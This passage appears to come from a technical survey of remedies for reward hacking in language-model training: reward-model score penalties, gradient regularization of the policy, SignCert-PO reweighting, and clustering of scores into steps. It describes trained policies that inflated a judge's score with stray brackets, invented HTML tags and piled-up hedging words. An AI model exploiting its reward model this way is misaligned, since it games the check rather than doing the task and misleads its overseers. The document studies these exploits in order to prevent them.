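|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty made the reward model rely less on style, which raised its accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones, with no overall gain. That may still be a good trade for policy training, because RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts policy quality and accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it.

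On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for its preference for long answers, the policy trained against the plain 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 8.41 percent, and the one trained against the regularized model (λ = 0.001) scored 9.02 percent. The 7 percent gain that Hong and colleagues report is relative, and the absolute gain is 0.6 percentage points. The difference in answer length is much clearer, with an average of 2,180 for the plain policy and 1,337 for the regularized one, and the shorter answers were not rated lower. A penalty on large scores could discourage padding, because each added sentence moves the score a little further from zero.

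### Centering without a gain

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, found no benefit from a similar penalty on reward models that judge text and images together. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 200,000 preference pairs, and raised the penalty's weight λ from 0 to 0.1. Benchmark performance generally fell as λ rose, so their final reward model omits the penalty. They trained a policy only against that final model, so they did not test the penalty in policy training.

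Their penalty is the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, λ · (r(chosen) + r(rejected))². It doesn't limit the gap between the scores. A pair with scores of 5 and −5 has a penalty of zero, while a pair with scores of 10 and 8 has a penalty of 324λ. The reward model can remove that penalty by subtracting 9 from every score for the prompt, which leaves the gap, the advantages and the optimal policy unchanged. A penalty of this form therefore constrains an offset that doesn't affect the optimal policy, so it can help only indirectly, by changing what the network learns.

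Penalizing the square of each score limits the gap between the two scores in a pair. For one pair with scores placed evenly around zero, adding λ times the average of the two squared scores to the Bradley-Terry loss puts the minimum at a gap of about 5.8 for λ = 0.001 and about 3.9 for λ = 0.01. Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The penalty limits the size of the scores but doesn't depend on how similar the two texts are, so a stray bracket could still add 3 points.

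The penalty formula that Hong and colleagues give squares the average score of the whole batch, which would let large positive and negative scores cancel. However, they analyze its gradient as if the penalty squared each response's score separately. It matters which form they used in training, because only the second would directly curb extreme scores.

The two studies also measured different things. Hong and colleagues found no overall gain on RM-Bench either, and at λ = 0.01 accuracy on easy pairs fell by 6.5 points. Their evidence for the penalty comes from unfamiliar responses and policy training, which Zhang and colleagues didn't use to test it. The images, training data and larger weights may also explain some of the difference.

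Two other proposals directly address the gap between the two responses' scores. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term that slows the gap's growth once the reward model's predicted preference is nearly certain. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) introduces NormBT, a normalization scheme for the Bradley-Terry loss.

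## Experiments that target sharpness while the policy trains

Tamber and colleagues made a reward model more robust before they trained a policy against it. A developer can also keep the reward model fixed and change how the policy learns from its scores. Ackermann and colleagues steer the policy away from regions where its expected score changes steeply, and Ono and colleagues give less weight to responses whose advantage could easily change sign. Both methods depend on reward hacks being sharp, or at least fragile. If hacks lie on plateaus or gentle slopes, it may be better to stop rewarding small differences in score.

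### From flat maxima to accurate scores

Ackermann and colleagues argue that penalizing large gradients leads training to flat maxima of the expected score, where the policy rarely writes two similar responses with very different scores. They also argue that the reward model is more accurate on the policy's responses when such pairs are rare.

The first step comes from earlier work on supervised learning. The other two use sharp pairs, meaning two responses within a distance δ of each other whose scores differ by more than K. Here K is a gap in score, not a Lipschitz constant. P is the probability that two responses sampled from the policy form a sharp pair.

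The second step treats the policy's output as a point c plus Gaussian noise Z. Suppose that shifting c by up to D never lowers the expected score by more than ℓ, and that the score's gradient changes by at most s per unit of distance. The slope of the score at c is then at most

G = ℓ/D + sD/2 + s · E‖Z‖

The slope can grow by at most s per unit of distance, so it stays below K/δ out to a radius r = (K/δ − G)/s. Two responses inside this radius can't form a sharp pair, so at least one of them has to fall outside it:

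P ≤ 2 · Pr(‖Z‖ > r)

A flatter maximum has a smaller ℓ, which makes r larger and the limit on P tighter. However, flatness affects the bound only when the policy isn't quite at the maximum for a given prompt. At an exact maximum, the gradient of the expected score is zero, and since the proof also assumes that the policy's weights can move c in any direction, the first two terms of G vanish. The rest of G depends only on the noise and on s, which is a property of the reward model. The policy is usually slightly off the maximum because one set of weights has to handle every prompt, but the result is still more about small gradients than wide peaks.

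The third step relies on the assumption from the first section that the true qualities of two responses within δ of each other differ by at most Lδ. The Bradley-Terry loss of the reward model then exceeds the loss of a perfect one by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

If K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the probability that people prefer the first response in a sharp pair lies between 0.378 and 0.622. The reward model gives a probability above 0.953 or below 0.047, so it is off by at least 0.33. The extra loss from one such pair is the KL divergence between the two probabilities, which is at least twice the square of their difference, or 0.218 here. With one pair in ten sharp, the average extra loss is at least about 0.022.

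This bound is loose. The smallest extra loss such a pair can cause is about 0.52, so the average would be at least 0.052. As K grows, the bound also levels off at about 0.028 for these values, while the actual loss keeps rising.

The larger problem is that the formula gives only a lower bound on the loss. Removing every sharp pair brings this bound to zero, but the loss can still be large. For example, the gentle preference for length described in the first section may produce no sharp pairs. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only the errors caused by sharp maxima.

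The argument assumes Gaussian noise, which language models don't have, and it also requires a distance between texts. They suggest measuring distance in the hidden space of the model being trained, where nearby texts might have similar meanings. But they point out that in a reasoning task, one could say that only one answer in one format deserves any reward, in which case true quality isn't Lipschitz. The support for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

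### A penalty on the policy's gradient

The method, gradient regularization, maximizes

J(φ) − (γ/2) · ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where J is the expected score, φ the policy's weights and γ the strength of the penalty. Unlike the gradient penalties of the earlier sections, this one acts on the policy's weights and leaves the reward model fixed.

Differentiating the penalty directly would need second derivatives. Ackermann and colleagues estimate the result from two ordinary gradients:

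1. Sample responses, score them, and compute the gradient g₁ of the policy's loss.
2. Shift the weights by ε · g₁, with ε = 0.001, and compute the gradient g₂ on the same responses.
3. Restore the weights and update them with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

The difference in the last step measures how the gradient changes along its own direction, which is also the direction in which its length changes fastest. The penalty adds little to the total time because generating responses takes most of it. In one mathematics run, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, and the penalty raised the time for the policy update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

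An invented policy with a single weight θ illustrates the penalty's effect. With probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the policy uses a trick that raises the score by h points. The expected gain is hp, and its gradient is hp(1 − p). The gradient is near zero when the trick is rare, peaks at h/4 when the policy uses the trick half the time, and returns to near zero when the policy almost always uses it. To go from rarely using the trick to almost always using it, the policy has to pass through the region where the gradient is largest.

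Suppose that γ = 2 and p starts at one in a thousand. The policy adopts the trick completely if it is worth 3 points, but stalls at about 13 percent if it is worth 6 points and at about 5 percent if it is worth 12. The penalty holds back large gains and lets small ones through. It would equally hold back a genuine improvement worth 6 points, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the gain is deserved or on how far apart the texts with and without the trick are. These thresholds don't carry over to a real policy, which has billions of interacting weights.

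### Reference resets and summarization

Ackermann and colleagues first studied an indirect way to reach flat regions, an existing method called Reference Resets. It replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy at regular intervals, usually every 200 steps in their experiments. They argue that ordinary training drifts towards flat regions if it continues after the score stops rising, and that this happens between resets.

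The task was TL;DR, in which a policy summarizes Reddit posts. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, stood in for human judges. It labeled the pairs used to train a smaller reward model, and later judged the policy's summaries against reference summaries. The table shows how often the policy's summary won. Pythia and Qwen2.5 are families of open language models.

| Policy | Fixed KL penalty | Reference Resets |
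|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, resets should have the same effect as a weaker penalty. Each period multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so the optimum after k periods is the same as that of a single run with penalty β/k. Five periods at β = 0.3 correspond to one run at 0.06. In practice, the two runs reached similar training scores, but the stand-in judge rated the policy trained with resets much higher, and no fixed β without resets matched it. The benefit must therefore come from the path training takes.

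To test whether flatness explains this, they followed a Pythia policy through training. They measured sharpness as the largest fall in expected score among 32 random shifts of the policy's weights, and the reward model's accuracy as its Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current responses. After each reset, the gradient norm rose sharply, then fell once the score had stabilized, and the sharpness and the loss fell with it. This fits the argument, but all three settle over a period of training, so the fact that they fell together doesn't show that flatness made the reward model more accurate.

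Another explanation doesn't involve flatness. Lowering β step by step without changing the reference model helped noticeably, but less than resets did. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the KL penalty, which after a reset keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous period.

The evidence for the explicit penalty on summarization is weaker. In single-run ablations with the smaller Pythia policy, its best result was 58.4 percent, which is below both figures in the table for that policy, although the settings may differ. The version closest to the theory, which samples new responses after shifting the weights, reached at most 53.0 percent. However, strong regularization of a Qwen policy lowered the reward model's loss on the policy's responses below its starting value, which neither a KL penalty nor resets did. This is the most direct support for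 the third step of the argument, though the loss also depends on how easy the policy's responses are to rank.

### Chat answers, mathematics and a language-model judge

The main tests of the explicit penalty used Qwen2.5 policies with three kinds of reward. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the reward model learned from preferences generated by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model that also judged the results. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one reward came from a program that checked the answer and the format. The other replaced the program's answer check with a score from 1 to 5, given by a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could see the correct answer. The table shows win rates against reference answers for AlpacaFarm and the share of correct answers for GSM8K.

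| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
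| GSM8K, language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularization had the best result in every row, without any KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline, including reward model training, two more times for the 1.5-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm policy. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty all three times. Reference Resets beat gradient regularization, 42.4 to 40.2 percent, in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. Gradient regularization had a larger advantage when the reward model was weaker, as expected if it works by preventing reward hacking.

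Hacking was clearest with the language-model judge. Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. The larger policy ended at 1.9 percent correct, far below where it started. The policies had learned to write excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. With gradient regularization they mostly avoided this, but the small policy still reached only 41.0 percent, against 56.2 percent when a program checked the answers. A weak judge with gradient regularization matched a 4-billion-parameter judge without it, in about the same training time (84 minutes against 88).

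The mathematics experiments used the KL penalty and gradient regularization with settings carried over from the chat experiments. A KL penalty tuned for mathematics might have done better.

The gains with the program are harder to connect to sharpness. The program can't score a wrong answer as correct. The unpenalized policy instead concentrated on the easier reward for correct formatting, which Ackermann and colleagues call a kind of reward hacking. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, showed a similar pattern. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent without the penalty and rose from 15.4 to 16.2 percent with it. A smoother score landscape can't explain this difference. The penalty probably also makes training more stable in general, which may explain some of the gains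 with reward models too.

In the runs with the language-model judge, the gradient norm rose when hacking began. Ackermann and colleagues read this as the policy climbing a sharp peak. But in the one-weight example, the gradient is largest when the policy uses a high-scoring trick about half the time, regardless of how the score varies between similar texts. The norm could therefore rise just because the policy is switching to something that scores much higher. A rising norm may help detect hacking, but it doesn't measure how sharply the score changes between similar texts.

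### Weighting responses by how easily their sign flips

Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), from Ono and colleagues, weights each response by its radius, which is how far the weights of the reward model's head would have to move to flip the sign of the response's advantage.

The first section gave the result, and the derivation is short. A response's advantage is A = w·(h − h̄), where h is its hidden state and h̄ the average hidden state of the group. If the head's weights w move by a vector v, the advantage changes by v·(h − h̄), which is at most ‖v‖ · ‖h − h̄‖. The shortest move that brings the advantage to zero therefore has length

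radius = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Now suppose that the true head lies somewhere within ε of the trained one. In the worst case, the size of the advantage shrinks by ε‖h − h̄‖, which is the same as multiplying the advantage by

weight = 1 − ε/radius

With ε = 0.05, a response with an advantage of 0.6 and a hidden state 3 away from the average has a radius of 0.2 and a weight of 0.75, so the policy update uses an advantage of 0.45. A response with an advantage of 0.1 and a distance of 4 has a radius of 0.025 and a weight of −1. Its advantage becomes −0.1, so the update makes the response less likely instead of more likely.

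They keep negative weights instead of cutting them off at zero, and they set ε separately for each batch so that a chosen share of the responses (40 percent in one experiment) gets a negative weight. A negative weight reverses a response's update, which is a stronger step than ignoring it with a weight of zero. If the reward model gets the sign of the advantage right more often than not, even for fragile responses, reversing it does harm on average, though these advantages are usually small.

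The invented example from the first section shows where the method helps. If all four hidden states are a distance of 4 from their average and ε = 0.1, every advantage moves 0.4 towards zero, and any advantage smaller than 0.4 in magnitude changes sign.

| Response | Advantage | After reweighting | If B had no scoring error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: vague | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| B: A plus a stray bracket | +2.2 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
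| C: clear and correct | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| D: correct but clumsy | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

Response C gets its correct sign back and the push against D shrinks, but the policy still learns to write the bracket. Ono and colleagues list this as a limitation because their method targets sign errors, while one large scoring error can shift the group average and flip the signs of the other responses.

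The method changes only the head, but the result may also reflect properties of the rest of the network. With a Pythia reward model, the rank correlation between the radius and how often the advantage kept its sign was 0.72 under random noise in all the weights and 0.67 under random noise in the token embeddings. The second correlation links the method to smoothness in the input. Some correlation is inevitable, though, because any kind of noise is less likely to flip the sign of a large advantage.

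Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with plain policy-gradient training and three other remedies for reward hacking. UWO trains three reward models and penalizes responses on which they disagree, BSPO changes how the reward model is trained, and AdvPO estimates the reward model's uncertainty from its last layer and its training data. The table gives win rates against reference responses, as judged by a stronger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano instead of humans.

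| Task and policy | Before | Plain | UWO | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
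| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. In the sixth, BSPO beat it by 12 points and plain training did about as well. SignCert-PO's lead was small for both 3-billion-parameter policies. On AlpacaFarm, the larger policy's result varied by 3.4 points between runs, more than SignCert-PO's lead over AdvPO. Several baselines ran only once. Ono and colleagues used the same judge to choose every method's settings and to measure the final win rates, so all the figures may be somewhat high.

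The largest gain, from 21.0 to 60.0 percent for the smallest Pythia policy, may partly reflect a weak baseline. Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy of the same size on the same task, with the same stand-in for human judgment, and reached 62.2 percent using plain training with a tuned KL penalty. They searched β from 0.03 to 0.08, while Ono and colleagues report results only up to 0.01. The two implementations of the penalty may not be equivalent, but a stronger KL penalty would probably have closed much of the gap.

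SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty either. With the penalty's weight β at 0.001, quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO, but at 0.005 and 0.01 the method gave better results than plain training. A training step took about as long as in plain training (7.47 seconds against 7.54), and the method needs neither extra reward models nor the original preference data. It helped most when the reward model had learned from relatively few preference pairs (116,000) and less as the data grew.

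### Sharp and wide exploits

None of these experiments directly measures whether a policy's hacks are sharp in text. The most direct test would be to slightly edit the responses of a policy that has begun to hack and see how quickly the scores fall. Kim and Sim measured something similar for image generators by shifting pixels. The excessive brackets that raised the language-model judge's score look like a case of sharpness, since they were only a few meaningless characters.

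By contrast, *Reward Under Attack* found that the high-scoring token sequences for a process reward model sat on wide, stable peaks, most clearly for one small model. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the gradient norm would be misleading in such a case, because it could stay low while the policy hacks the reward model.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, deliberately produced a gradual exploit. They built preference data in which most pairs favored following instructions and the rest favored hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe" in answers of equal correctness. They trained a reward model on this data and a policy against that model. When 20 percent of the pairs favored hedging, the policy first got better at following instructions and then got worse, while its answers filled up with hedges. Asked a riddle about a place that is easy to enter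 and hard to leave, the policy answered that it was a casino, possibly a nightclub, but likely a casino. Each hedging word probably raised the score only a little, so the policy could increase its reward gradually by adding more of them.

### Scores in steps

Viswanathan and colleagues trace such exploits to oversensitivity, their term for a reward model giving different scores to equally good answers. The policy then learns from the difference. One of their prompts was to name a 2019 Wimbledon champion, which has several correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, a men's doubles champion. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won no Wimbledon title that year.

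Even a reward model that never ranks a worse answer above a better one can be oversensitive. Suppose quality comes in two levels, one unit apart, and the reward model adds noise of up to half a unit up or down. It then always ranks a good answer above a bad one, but two equally good answers almost never tie. If a developer counts score gaps below some tolerance as ties, the best compromise is a tolerance of two thirds of a unit, which separates good from bad 78 percent of the time and ties equal answers 89 percent of the time. Classifying each answer by whether its score falls above or below the midpoint between the two levels gets both right every time.

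Real reward models don't come with known levels, so the method has to estimate them for each group of responses:

1. Score each response, then score it four more times with dropout, which switches off a random 2 percent of the network's units. The spread of these scores estimates the reward model's uncertainty.
2. For every pair of responses, compute the probability that their scores differ by less than a margin Δ, treating the scores as independent Gaussians.
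3. Group the responses into clusters so that this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair in a cluster.
4. Give each response the rank of its cluster as its reward.

For Skywork V1, the margin is 10 points and the threshold is 0.8. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, two responses can share a cluster when their scores are less than about 7.6 apart. The table applies this cutoff to seven of the Wimbledon answers.

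| Answer | Correct? | Score | Reward after clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 | 1 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 | 1 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 | 1 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 | 0 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 | 0 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 | 0 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 | 0 |

Clustering removes the differences among the three top answers, so the policy no longer learns to prefer Djokovic to Hsieh. It can't fix the ranking, and two correct answers end up tied with two wrong ones.

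A reward with steps isn't Lipschitz. Two responses on either side of a boundary differ by a full point however similar they are, so the ratio of the change in reward to the distance between the texts has no upper bound. The clustered reward isn't a function of the text alone, because it also depends on which other responses are in the group. It can still reduce hacking, because it removes the small gains that a Lipschitz constraint allows. An extra hedging word doesn't raise the reward unless it moves the response into the next cluster.

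Tied scores also stay tied under GRPO, whose rescaling can make tiny score differences large. If all the responses in a group fall into one cluster, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change.

Clustering scores into steps doesn't help against a spike. In the first section's example, the scores were 1.2, 4.8, 2.4 and 2.0. If clustering puts the three lower scores together, only response B gets a reward of 1, so its advantage is +0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. The policy still learns to write the bracket, and the reward no longer distinguishes the vague answer from the two correct ones.

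In the hedging experiment, clustering let hedging increase somewhat but preserved the policy's ability to follow instructions. Clipping the extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well when 10 percent of the pairs favored hedging and failed badly at 20 percent.

Viswanathan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against four public reward models, with and without clustering, and tested it on tasks with checkable answers, so the result doesn't depend on another reward model or a language-model judge. The table gives accuracy on MATH, averaged over three runs, for two strengths of the KL penalty. Before this training, the model scored 47.2 percent.

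| Reward model | β = 0.01, original | β = 0.01, clustered | β = 0.05, original | β = 0.05, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Clustering helped most with the reward models that had reduced the policy's accuracy the most. Training against ArmoRM more than halved the policy's accuracy, and clustering recovered much of the loss, but the policy was still less accurate than the untrained model. With the two Skywork models, the original scores already worked fairly well, and clustering added little or did harm.

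Across all tasks, Viswanathan and colleagues count 10 of 24 comparisons in which clustering was better by more than one standard deviation, and none in which it was significantly worse. But a large drop can still fall short of significance. With Skywork V2 at β = 0.05, clustering lowered average accuracy by 18 points because one clustered run collapsed into answering the examples in its prompt instead of the question. That run also raised the standard deviation to 28 points, so the drop doesn't count as significant.

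Clustering also makes the reward model worse at telling good answers from bad ones. On a benchmark of questions with several equally good answers, it raised the share of equal answers that the reward model GRM treated as ties from 41.4 to 78.5 percent, but the share of good answers that GRM clearly separated from bad ones fell from 97.0 to 82.6 percent. The right margin differs between reward models, from 0.08 for ArmoRM to 10 for the Skywork models, and Viswanathan and colleagues chose these values with only 13 handwritten prompts. The extra scoring passes slowed training by about 15 percent.
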